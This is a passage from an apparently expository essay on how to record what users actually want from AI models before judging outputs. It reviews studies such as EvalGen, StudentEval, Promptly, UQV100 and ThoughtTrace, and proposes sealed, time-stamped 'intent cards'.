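All this assumes that the manager had something definite in mind. Library researchers doubted that long before chatbots existed. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Robert Taylor, 1968) describes four stages that a question goes through. It begins as a "visceral" need, perhaps a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. It becomes a conscious but rambling description in the person's mind, then a formal statement. Finally, the person adjusts the question to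 what they expect the library can supply. Taylor called this version the compromised need. A good librarian works backwards from it by asking, among other things, why the person wants to know and what sort of answer they would accept.

Taylor's stages describe how librarians and inquirers deal with each other, and Taylor did not measure how much a typical question changes from stage to stage. Still, the parallel with prompts is close, because a prompt is a compromised question, shaped by what the user thinks a model can do and how much they feel like typing. A card written before the prompt could record the second or third stage, but not the first, because at that stage the user can't put the need into words.

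The information scientist Nicholas Belkin made a stronger argument in 1980. He argued that people search for information because they have noticed an anomaly in what they know, such as a gap or a contradiction, and that they usually can't specify what would resolve it. Search systems of the time matched the words of a request with the words of documents, as if the request described the document the person needed. Belkin proposed that systems start from a description of the person's problem instead. The fund manager can probably explain that the fund has money to invest and that nobody there understands online education, but would need to know the market already to list the facts a useful report must contain. The final goal may be the part the manager can state most reliably, which is another reason to put it on the card.

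Psychologists found that people who can state a preference may have formed it only when asked. Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The best-known evidence comes from experiments he began with Sarah Lichtenstein around 1970. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of winning a small amount and one with a low chance of a larger amount. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting values they already held, choosing and pricing should have ranked the bets in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

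The two bets in such experiments are usually worth about the same on average, so people have little reason to prefer either, and the method of asking can determine which they choose. A manager whose partners refuse to read past page two has a strong reason to want a short report, so the method of asking is less likely to change the answer. The finding is more worrying for the finer details of a card, such as whether sources matter twice or three times as much as the choice of currency. Ranking those items might well produce a different answer from dividing points among them.

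The most direct evidence about AI outputs comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The task they supplied was to extract the names of companies, people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and then saw how well the automatic checks matched their grades.

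Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure how to treat hashtags until different outputs handled them differently, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs.

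Nine people are too few to show how common drift is. The participants also worked on tweets the researchers supplied, because their own work might have been confidential. Some of the drift may therefore come from participants learning an unfamiliar task, which would be less of a problem for users who bring their own. And the participants were writing rules to cover 100 outputs, while the fund manager needs one good document.

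The two kinds of drift also have different consequences for a gold intent. A participant who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake may have noticed something they would have wanted all along. But when participants relax "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produces, they have begun to base their standard on the outputs. If users wrote their cards that way, each output would influence the reference used to judge it, which is the incorporation bias medical researchers try to avoid. Refusing to let criteria change has a drawback too. One participant twice admitted to failing an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

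### Requirements that exist beforehand

Many wants are fixed before the user types anything. The manager knows who will read the brief and when the partners meet, and no output will change either. A record of these requirements can be complete and correct on the first attempt, even if the user's other preferences change later.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the details often missing from queries to language models. Some concern the response, such as its length, format or intended audience. A person who asks for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland has a budget, and a person baking a first pumpkin pie may have to avoid gluten and finish within an hour. Others are facts about the user. Whether coffee is good for someone may depend on whether they have high blood pressure, which they may have even if they have never thought about it in connection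 with coffee.

Such gaps are common. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, and three models all classified 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context. The models also wrote follow-up questions to get that context, and human reviewers judged about 76% of a sample of those questions important. However, nobody put the questions to the users who had sent the queries. The study is good evidence that the answers would often change what counts as a good response, but it doesn't show that the users had answers ready.

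The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, which Gabriel cites in a footnote, is compatible with both sides. Bratman holds that intentions are parts of larger plans, which are typically partial, and that people fill in the details when they need them. The manager may firmly intend to decide by Friday using a two-page analysis, but have no view yet on which countries it should cover. Reading a draft might settle the choice of countries without changing the deadline or the length. If Bratman is right, criteria drift in one part of an intent is no reason to doubt the rest, and a record should mark which parts are still open.

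### Recording an intent that is partly open

The reference can leave room for open details by recording a set of acceptable outcomes. The set would include any brief of up to two pages that gives the fund what it needs, with or without tables. A full model answer works badly for this kind of task because a judge might mark down a brief that is organised differently but would serve the fund just as well.

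A distribution over readings suits a different situation, in which the person making the record doesn't know which of several intents the user had. For the ten people who all typed "analyse the online education market", it would assign a probability of 0.4 to the student's overview, 0.3 to the investor's analysis and 0.3 to the school owner's. If p_k is the probability of reading k, and s_k is the score an output would get if that reading were correct, the output's expected score is

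E = Σ p_k s_k

An overview that is perfect for students and useless to everyone else gets 0.4. A compromise that gives each group half of what it wanted gets 0.5, so it ranks higher. That may be the right ranking for a company choosing one default answer for all ten people. But for the fund, only one reading is correct, and the manager can say which one it is.

Malaviya and colleagues avoid averaging by choosing one answer to each follow-up question, so that the judge receives a single consistent description of a possible user. With this context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among human judges and 3 to 10 among LLM judges. Some pairs of models also swapped places in the rankings, so the choice of reading can decide which model wins. But GPT-4o picked the answers, and its picks were not based on how often real users would give them. A distribution over readings also needs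 probabilities, and taking them from a language model's idea of a plausible user brings back the shared guesses that a gold intent is supposed to replace.

If users change their minds, the record can keep both the old and new versions, with dates. Suppose the manager writes a card on Monday morning, before typing the prompt. After reading the first brief, the manager realises that the fund also needs to know how many customers cancel their courses each year, and adds this in a second version with the date and the reason. Someone who judges the first brief by the second version will fault it for omitting something the manager had not yet thought of. But if they use only the first version, a brief that raised cancellations unasked would get no credit for what may be its most useful paragraph.

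Researchers can report both scores, but an experiment that compares prompts should use the first version as its main reference. The manager could not have put a later want into the original prompt, and only the first version is unaffected by the outputs. Later versions matter more for judging a long conversation, where part of the job is helping users find out what they want. Some benchmarks change the intent midway for this reason.

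The best time to write the first version of the card is before the user writes the prompt. A user who has already shortened the request to five words may leave the same things out of the card. The drawback is that someone who has just listed their requirements will probably write a better prompt than usual. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by having some users write prompts without a card and comparing the two sets of prompts.

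### An intent card for the market analysis

The four-item card was enough to show why scoring an output against its own prompt can go wrong. A fuller card might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final goal | Decide whether the fund should make its first investment in online education |
| Required | (1) Is about the online education market; (2) is no longer than two pages; (3) is written for the partners of a small investment fund; (4) covers both likely returns and main risks, so that the partners can decide whether to invest |
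| Preferences, with weights | A source for every figure (3); amounts in euros (1) |
| Exclusions | No recommendation to invest or not to invest; no history of online learning |
| Indifferent | Tables or plain text; which method of analysis |
| Undecided | Which countries to cover |
| Recorded | Version 1, Monday 9:10, before the prompt |

The record separates required items from preferences because a simple tally would let one make up for the other. A twelve-page report that got everything right except the length would meet five of the six items, or 83%, and the partners still wouldn't read it. One participant in a study by Shankar and colleagues made the same distinction, between criteria where a failure can be acceptable and others where "this must absolutely pass". The preferences field keeps a missing source from disqualifying a brief that the fund could use.

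The fourth required item used to be "helps the fund decide whether to invest". It now names returns and risks, because a judge can check for those without guessing what would help. Loose wording caused trouble in the EvalGen study, where every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore a tag like #Nike, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same automatic check, which looked for the hash character and matched only the second person's grades. If the record keeps the final goal in its own field, a judge can refer to it when an item's wording is unclear.

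Weights stop a minor preference from counting as much as a major one. They are also the entries most exposed to Slovic's problem, since few people have a ready answer to how many times more they care about sources than about euros. Two or three coarse levels are safer than a scale out of 100. If the ranking of the prompts changes when a researcher replaces 3 and 1 with 2 and 1, the result depends on a number the user may have made up on the spot. (How to turn the whole card into a score is a larger question.)

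The record should include what the user wants left out, because judges tend to see extra material as a bonus. These partners want to make up their own minds, so the brief shouldn't end with a firm recommendation, even though many readers would admire one. Peng's prompt format has a place for exclusions, and the published example, a report on electric cars for senior executives, rules out investment advice.

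The same format shows why a card needs a field for indifference. The user can lock the value under any of Peng's eight headings if the output must not depart from it, and the tool fills in every heading the user leaves blank. An unlocked value could therefore be a mild preference or something the tool supplied and the user never thought about. When the card lists "which method of analysis" under indifferent, a judge has no reason to reward the AI-expanded prompt for choosing a standard framework, or to penalise another output for not using one.

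Being undecided is different from being indifferent. The manager may care a great deal about which countries the brief covers once they have thought about it. A judge should leave the point out of the score for version 1, and the manager can settle it in version 2. Without this field, a researcher who pressed for an answer would probably get one, and a preference the manager made up on the spot would look as firm as the page limit.

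The time stamp guards against someone adjusting the card, deliberately or not, to suit the outputs. Peng's format includes a creation time and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. An intent card could use both. A date alone is weak protection because anyone who edits the card can also edit the date. The hash is useful only if someone outside the experiment receives a copy of it before the first output exists. Even then, it proves only that the text hasn't changed, not that the manager meant it.

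## Can researchers assign people a goal and then collect their prompts?

A researcher who doubts that users can fill in an intent card accurately can instead assign participants a goal and use that goal as the reference. It exists before anyone writes a prompt, and participants can't change it after seeing the outputs.

The researcher starts by fixing a goal, such as a program that turns certain inputs into certain outputs, and conveys it to participants without supplying the words for it, perhaps as a picture. Participants then write prompts and a model answers them. Finally, the researcher checks each output against the goal and ignores the prompt. (Some benchmarks give the goal to a simulated user, a language model told to act as the user.)

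Participants will copy a written task description if researchers give them one. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of schoolchildren in which up to 49% of submissions for the harder kinds of problem repeated the description an expert had written. Such prompts show how well the expert writes rather than how well the children do.

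### Beginners describing programs

For *STUDENTEVAL*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students at three American universities and colleges, all of whom had taken exactly one programming course. For each problem, students saw a function's signature (the line of Python that gives its name and inputs) and at least three tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. They described the function in English, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, wrote a program from the signature and the description. The software ran the program on the tests and showed the student any failures, and the student could then revise the description or move on. Each student worked on 8 of the 48 problems, and every problem received at least 14 prompts.

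One problem gave students a shopping list and a sales tax rate. A student explained that the program should multiply each quantity by its price, add the results and apply the tax. That gives 15.4401 on the first test, but the expected answer is 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next program passed. The tests exposed an omission that a judge with only the prompt would have missed.

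Babe and colleagues checked beforehand that Codex could write a working program for every problem from an expert's description, so a student's failure did not mean the task was beyond the model. They also checked how often Codex succeeded from the function signature alone. The average was about 5%, but the rate was 92.5% for "exp", a function that raises each number in a list to a given power. Nguyen and colleagues report that 85% of the students who tried this problem solved it, but because Codex rarely needed a description, researchers can learn almost nothing about the students' descriptions from that result.

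Students succeeded on 187 of 637 first attempts, or 29%. They solved another 185 problems after revising, which brings the total to about 58%.

Some of these successes were luck, since a model can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt. Babe and colleagues took the first and last prompts and ran each one 200 times on five other models, recording the share of programs that passed every test. Nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for students passed less than a fifth of the time on the smaller models, compared with fewer than 3% on the larger ones. One description that looks clear to a human reader led StarCoderBase, an openly available model, to write at least seven functions that behaved differently. Researchers who run each prompt only once will therefore mistake some lucky prompts for good ones.

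The choice of prompts also affected which model looked best. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48% on HumanEval, a standard test with expert-written prompts, while StarCoderBase scored 30%. On student prompts that had succeeded at the first attempt, StarCoderBase led by 65% to 45%. Those prompts had worked with Codex, however, so selecting them may favour models that respond to descriptions as Codex does. On first prompts that had failed, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly ahead.

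### Missing information and wrong words

Babe and colleagues found that some prompts didn't make clear whether a function should return or print its result. Prompts containing standard terms such as "return" and "list" also tended to work better, which suggests that beginners fail because they lack the vocabulary.

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested that explanation on the same prompts. They replaced technical terms with the words students use, and vice versa, then ran the edited prompts on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Correcting the students' terms did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words made the results worse, such as "set" for "list", because a set is a different kind of object in Python.

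Missing information in the prompts mattered more. Experienced programming teachers broke each goal into "clues", usually three to six, such as the rule about rounding, and marked which clues each prompt contained. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue, compared with 40% when at least one was missing.

A form of incorporation bias probably inflates the gap somewhat, because the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. The 40% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". Lucchetti and colleagues explain most of the exceptions they examined. In some, the function's name supplied the missing clue, and in others the student had written the answers to the tests into the prompt. A program built from such answers passes the tests without achieving the goal,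 so even a reference made of tests can lead to a wrong judgment of an output.

A list of clues, which is close to an intent card, helps distinguish prompts that leave out information from prompts that the model misreads. In the shopping problem, the student left something out. In another problem, a student's prompt contained every clue, but the model confused "planets", the name of the function's input, with planets in general. Rewriting the first prompt adds information about the goal, but fixing the second failure takes a model that reads the prompt correctly.

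Because the tests are automatic, participants also don't have to decide whether the code works. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 beginners and found that understanding generated code was a barrier. Students working alone would accept some wrong programs, so their success rate is probably lower outside the laboratory than in the tests.

### Goals shown as pictures

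*Promptly* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2023) showed students programming goals as animations of about ten seconds, in which someone types an input and a program responds. Students in a first-year Python course at the University of Auckland wrote their prompts in a web tool, also called Promptly. As in StudentEval, the tool ran the generated code on tests and let students revise their prompts but not the code.

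*Prompt Problems* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller report, covering 58 students in a first programming course and 182 in a second. The two reports overlap, since they describe the same first-year problems and quote some of the same prompts. Twenty of the 58 beginners solved all three of their problems, as did 114 of the 182 more advanced students. The last problem in the second course had a success rate of 99%, but students could reach it only by solving the two before it. Taking part was also optional, so the results may not represent either class.

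The beginners' hardest problem showed five competition judges holding up scores, with the highest and lowest crossed out. The goal was a program that averages the middle three. One student thought the program should pick numbers within 0.5 of each other, and wrote 101 words describing how. Another copied the example inputs and outputs into the prompt and asked the model to replicate the program. This student submitted the same prompt four times, and it failed every time.

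The student with the 101-word prompt was trying to get something other than what the researchers wanted, so even a program that did exactly what the student had in mind would have failed the researchers' tests. A low success rate can therefore mean that people wrote poor prompts or that they misunderstood the picture. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking participants to work out the correct output for a new input before they write a prompt.

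Denny and colleagues note that some goals, such as sorting a list alphabetically, are easy to put into words but hard to draw. They also point out that blind students need a text description of each picture, which may give them wording for their prompts or draw their attention to irrelevant details. Many current assistants also accept images, so researchers who use pictures have to stop participants from just uploading them.

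In *From Prompts to Propositions*, Alfageeh, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 1,872 Promptly prompts from 203 students. They had GPT-4 turn each prompt into a list of requirements, much as the teachers had marked clues by hand. A manual check found 225 of 234 lists correct, so a model can probably take over much of this work. The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that failing students often change their prompts more. The average change between prompts was smaller in failed sequences (0.71) than in successful ones (0.83), and the difference was not statistically significant.

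### Copying a target image

When the goal is an image, participants can see all of it at once. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues showed each of 1,893 people one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible. Each participant used one of three OpenAI image systems, assigned at random: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%.

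To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that represents each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. A second measure, designed to be closer to human judgement, gave consistent results.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Either the better model or the better prompts could have produced the gain, so Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. This table gives the change in similarity from the original DALL-E 2 result:

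| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

If Q(m, p) is the average similarity when model m receives prompts written for model p, the total gain splits into two parts:

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

Changing the model while keeping the old prompts had an effect of 0.0084. The paper gives the effect of changing the prompts on the new model as 0.0079. Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the gain came from people adapting their prompts.

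That share depends on the order of the two changes. If the prompts change first, on the old model, they add 0.0020, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. The order Jahani and colleagues chose suits a company that wants to know what it loses if it upgrades its model but keeps its old prompts. The table is a better guide than either percentage to which change matters more in general, because the new prompts helped only when the new model could use their extra detail.

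This kind of analysis needs many prompts with the same known goal. If every participant had wanted a different picture, one group's goals might have been harder than the other's, and researchers would have had no target to measure against.

The automatic rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details to the participant's request or slightly changed it. Invented details make a copy of a picture less accurate, though some of Peng's results suggest they can help a market report.

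Anyone can run the StudentEval prompts on a current model, because the tests still define the goals. Lucchetti and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and found the prompts still challenging. But the students wrote them while seeing output from Codex, a 2021 model, and would have adapted their prompts to a newer one, so the prompts' success rates on a current model are a poor guide to how beginners do with the models of 2026. A current model might well round a bill to two decimal places without being told to, but no model can infer an arbitrary rule that appears only in the tests.

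### Written backstories

Few everyday requests come with tests or a target picture. Researchers who study search engines convey more open-ended goals with a backstory, a short account of a situation in which someone needs information. In *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues wrote backstories for 100 topics and asked crowd workers what they would type into a search engine. The 263 workers supplied 10,835 queries, of which 5,764 were distinct after the researchers corrected spelling and removed trivial differences.

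About 108 people responded to each backstory, and they produced an average of 57.7 different queries per backstory, with a range of 19 to 101. So people who start from the same few sentences still make widely varying requests. An evaluation that uses one prompt per goal may depend heavily on which wording it includes.

In *Where Do Queries Come From?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) sent these queries to Google to measure how much the wording mattered. Result lists from different queries for the same backstory had an average similarity of 0.33, where 1 means identical. Repeating the same query gave 0.97, so very little of the difference came from Google changing its results between searches. They also describe an earlier study, *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2015), in which query wording affected search quality more than either the topic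 or the search method did.

The backstories use pronouns to avoid supplying an obvious query. In one, the reader has dreamed of a fishing holiday in Maryland and may need a fishing licence, and the story ends by asking how to get "one". But the story still contains all three words of "maryland fishing license", the most common of the 53 different queries. People who really needed a licence might have typed the same thing, so the match doesn't prove that the story influenced participants. But the experiment cannot show which words they would have chosen on their own. Some workers also asked whether a licence was needed, which is a different question from how to get one.

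Software also can't test whether a web page helps someone who wants to fish in Maryland. Bailey and colleagues recruited 179 other workers to judge pages against the backstories. Their agreement was 0.26 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The judges often disagreed about what would serve a goal, even though they had all read the same description of it. Some may have been careless, despite the quality checks, but a story of a few sentences also leaves a lot open, such as how much detail the person needs. So even a researcher who knows exactly what the story contains may not know how well an output serves the goal.

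### Borrowed goals

Participants in these experiments had no use for the outputs. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that people are less invested in artificial information needs than in their own, and conclude that studies using artificial needs offer limited insight into how people form queries in practice. A participant with nothing at stake may stop at the first wording that comes to mind, but one competing for an $8 bonus may spend 20 minutes on a picture that an ordinary user would have abandoned after two attempts.

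People may also leave out different things when the goal is not theirs. The student with the shopping list omitted the rounding rule because it was easy to overlook in the tests. The fund manager may omit the two-page limit because everyone at the fund already knows about it. A participant who had just read a backstory in which the partners refuse to read past page two would probably include the limit, because it would be fresh in their mind. Backstories may therefore understate how much users leave unsaid, while tests and pictures may overstate it. None of these experiments had the same people write prompts for both assigned goals and their own, which would be the most direct way to test this.

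Differences between prompts in an experiment are more reliable than the overall success rates, because every participant is pursuing an assigned goal. If prompts with a certain clue succeed more often than prompts without it, low motivation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But an experiment can't show how often real users would include that clue or how much they would care about the result.

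### Requests that can't be assigned this way

The design works best when the researcher can show the desired result or test for it. Writing programs and copying pictures fit well, and so would converting a table from one layout to another. In each, the participant can see what a correct output looks like before writing the prompt.

Real users often can't see the result they want before they ask for it. A person who asks why their tomato plants are dying doesn't have the answer, and showing it to a participant would remove the reason for asking. The market analysis has the same problem. A finished brief would show participants what to ask for, including facts about online education that the manager would learn only by reading it. Researchers could instead write a backstory describing the fund and the decision, but participants could again borrow its words for their prompts, and human or LLM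 judges would have to do the scoring.

An assigned target also can't represent users who don't care about some details or haven't decided what they want. Jahani and colleagues scored similarity to the whole picture, but someone who wants an illustration for a brochure may care about the mood and not the position of a chair. Another user may ask for three possible slogans to find out what they like.

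Other requests depend on the user's own history. A user might ask an assistant to reply to their sister's email in their usual tone, but a participant assigned this goal doesn't know the sister or have a usual tone with her. Someone deciding whether to leave a job draws on years of experience, and a participant couldn't absorb it all from a paragraph of written description.

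## Can users record their own intent?

A person deciding whether to leave a job already has years of experience that a hired participant couldn't absorb from reading a paragraph. The obvious way to learn what this person wants from a model is to ask them, either before the first prompt, during the conversation or after it ends. Asking before the first prompt may change the prompt, and asking during the conversation may change the rest of it. If researchers wait until the end, the output may change what the person says they wanted.

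### A card sealed before the first prompt

Suppose the fund manager joins a study and brings the market analysis as a real task. Before opening the chat window, the manager fills in an intent card. The researcher sends a hash of the card to someone outside the experiment, then locks the card and hides it from the manager, who might otherwise copy it into the prompt. The manager then types a request as usual. A judge scores the output against the card, which the model never receives.

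No study on arXiv, the preprint server that carries much of the research on language models, seems to follow this whole procedure, but several include part of it. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark made from recordings of people working at a command line, annotators wrote down each user's intent before seeing the task that software had generated from the recording. This kept the generated task from influencing the record, but the annotators were outsiders who had to infer the intent.

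Two studies of image generators had participants judge images against their own intent. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025), participants described their own distress before any image existed, and later rated how well each image would help them express it to others. But GPT-4o built the image prompts from those descriptions, so they could not serve as an independent record. In *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method* (2025), participants imagined a picture to help them remember a Japanese word, then chose the generated image closest to it. Nobody recorded the imagined picture separately, and it may have shifted towards the best image available.

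The nearest precedent uses a label instead of a written card. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed computer science students for four months as they built a web application with help from GPT-4. Before each conversation, a student had to choose one of seven intentions, such as generating code or debugging, or write a different one, and could not change it afterwards. Two of the researchers later read 135 conversations and labeled the prompts themselves. In about a quarter of the conversations, their label for the first prompt differed from the student's choice. Every prompt matched the choice in only 39% of conversations.

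Wittig and colleagues suggest that early-career developers have trouble deciding in advance what they want from a model. The categories may also cause some of the mismatches. Of the conversations that students marked as code generation, 37% opened with a mismatch, compared with 11% of those marked as debugging. Many prompts in the code generation conversations asked how the programming language worked. A student who wants working code may well start with such a question. The student would then have recorded the final goal correctly, while the researchers labelled the first step towards it.

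The study can't show whether choosing a label changed what students typed, because all three groups had to choose one. For one group, the system also passed the label to the model.

### When users choose from a researcher's list

Ready-made categories worked much worse in an older study of search engines. In *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) surveyed 549 people on T-Online, a large German search portal, just after they had entered a query. Respondents first said whether they wanted a specific website they already knew. They were then asked why they were searching and given answers to choose from, such as buying a product, downloading a file or playing a game. Finally, they described the perfect result in their own words.

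The researchers then checked whether the answers were plausible. An answer failed if, for example, the query was "Facebook.com" but the searcher denied looking for a particular site. It also failed if the searcher's description of a perfect result, such as "To select intelligently", showed that they were thinking of their searches in general. About 76% of the answers failed at least one check, and the researchers concluded that asking searchers about their own queries did not produce satisfactory results.

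That figure probably overstates how badly people know their own intentions. Some of the checks rely on an outsider's reading of the query. Lewandowski and colleagues treat "eBay" as a commercial search, but a person could type it to read news about the company. Their own explanations are that the questions may have been confusing, people may not have read the instructions, and some may not have known what they were looking for. People who entered the same query rarely chose the same categories, but the researchers acknowledge that one query can express many needs.

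The free-text check accounts for a large share of the failures. By the paper's figures, only about 133 of the 260 answers that passed the other three checks also passed this one. The rest came from people who seem to have misunderstood which search the survey was about. A researcher can make that mistake less likely by naming the task at the top of the card and asking the manager to read one item back in the context of that task. A card also lets people describe what they want without first learning a researcher's definition of a "transactional" query.

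### How writing a card can change the prompt

Filling in the card may change the prompt a user writes, even if they fill it in perfectly. *CoPrompter* (2024) describes a tool that turns a person's guidelines for a model into a checklist. Participants wrote guidelines for generating an article on a topic they liked, then reviewed the checklist before analysing their prompts. They reported that seeing their guidelines broken into smaller pieces helped them understand their requirements and notice missing ones, and they often added new items. Some also loosened an item, such as by replacing an exact word count with a range.

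An intent card would probably have a similar effect. The fund manager might write "no longer than two pages", realise that the prompt doesn't include this limit, and add it. Researchers call this reactivity, meaning that measuring something changes it.

Reactivity could bias a comparison of prompt formats even if every participant writes a card. A tool that asks users about length, audience and purpose most helps people who would otherwise forget to mention them. If writing the card has already reminded them, their plain prompts will improve and the tool will look less useful than it is.

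Some users will also have little to put on a card. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on people using AI for mathematical discovery, argues that users typically can't fully describe their objective before they start, and work it out by experimenting. Open-ended mathematics may be an extreme case. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of intent in tools for creative work with AI, distinguishes users with no settled target from those with a broad target and those who have a settled target but express it badly.

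A sealed card works well for a user with a settled target. Someone with a broad target can record the goal and mark the rest as undecided. A person without a target can record not much more than the problem they hope to solve, so a score based on that card would mean very little. Researchers can ask each participant how settled the request is and report the results separately for each level. Excluding people without a target would limit the findings to users who know what they want.

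### Notes written during the conversation

If users can't say everything they want in advance, they can write it down as the conversation proceeds. The largest collection of such notes comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. These people wrote 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations with 20 language models.

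Each participant thought of two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each. Every message they sent had a button under it for adding their reasons for sending it, and every reply had one for adding their reaction. The model never saw these notes. Over three-quarters of them were between 4 and 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

In the paper's opening example, a user's notes record things their messages leave out. Their request for help preparing for a trip reads like a generic travel question, but their first note shows that they are anxious and have little experience of travelling abroad. The assistant returns a standard checklist. In a second note, the user complains that the checklist is generic and ignores the conference they are going to, but their next message only asks for a structured breakdown.

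Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to score how fully each message covered the user's reason for sending it, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22, between capturing part of the reason but not its core (3) and capturing most of it (4). Messages covered users' reactions to the previous reply less fully, with an average of 2.00.

The researchers also tested whether leading models of the time could guess the content of the notes from the conversation. On a similar scale, guesses by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The models did worse on reactions even though they could usually also read the user's next message.

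LLM judges produced all of these similarity scores. No model scored its own guesses, which guards against one known bias, but the scores still depend on how strictly a judge interprets phrases such as "partial match". The highest realistic score is also unknown, because even if a user wrote the same note again a day later, the two versions might not score 5.

Some notes would be hard to match because they contain so little information. When GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons into categories, 37% concerned the user's goal or motivation, and about 30% concerned background, constraints or expectations about content and style, all of which would be useful on an intent card. Another 21% concerned continuing the task; one of the paper's examples is "trying to conclude". A model that fails to guess such a note may still understand what the user wants.

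### Dissatisfaction that users kept to themselves

Jin and colleagues report 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. If users complain in private more than twice as often as they do to the model, a researcher who reads only the messages will miss many failures.

However, the researchers counted the two kinds of complaint differently. They counted a note if GPT-5.4 had sorted it into one of three types of dissatisfaction: missing or irrelevant content, poor presentation, or the wrong length or level of detail. For the messages, GPT-5.4 only decided whether each follow-up showed that the user was satisfied. The reaction box also had a prompt for users to say where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, so it invited criticism in a way that an ordinary chat doesn't. Users could also write a note about the last reply in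 a conversation, which has no follow-up message.

The researchers also dropped notes and messages of fewer than six words. That excludes clear complaints such as "Too long", which the paper gives as an example of dissatisfaction. The counts are good evidence that users leave many complaints unspoken, but a different way of counting could easily change the ratio of 2.2 to 1.

There is some evidence that the notes contain real information about what users wanted. When three models predicted each user's next message from the conversation alone, their predictions scored an average of 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real one. With the notes added, the average rose to 30.6. This test used only notes that an LLM judge had rated as informative, so the gain from a typical note is probably smaller.

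The timing of the notes complicates this result. Participants could write notes at any point, even after the ten minutes had run out. Someone who added a reaction after sending the next message may have described what they had already asked for, which would make that message easy to "predict". Reasons have a similar problem. The button for adding them appeared under a message already sent, so users could read the reply before explaining why they had asked.

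Each note has a time stamp, so researchers could repeat the test using only reaction notes that users saved before their next message. In a new study, the software could hold back each reply until the user had saved a reason. That would keep the reply from influencing the reason, but it would also make the conversation slower and less natural.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on replies that GPT-5.4 had rewritten to address complaints. One version was trained on fixes for complaints in the notes, and the other on fixes for complaints in the messages. On Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, the notes version won 48.1% of its comparisons and the messages version won 43.6%. The notes version had 1,000 training examples and the messages version had 450, so the notes may have helped partly by supplying more examples. Arena-Hard uses its own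 prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that the notes version gave better replies to the people who wrote the notes.

Jin and colleagues explain in the paper's appendix on limitations that writing notes can alter a conversation. People who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt cleaner intentions or more extreme preferences, because these are easier to put into words. The researchers therefore treat the notes as what people reported thinking, which may differ from what they thought. The tutorial may have added to the pressure by telling participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes.

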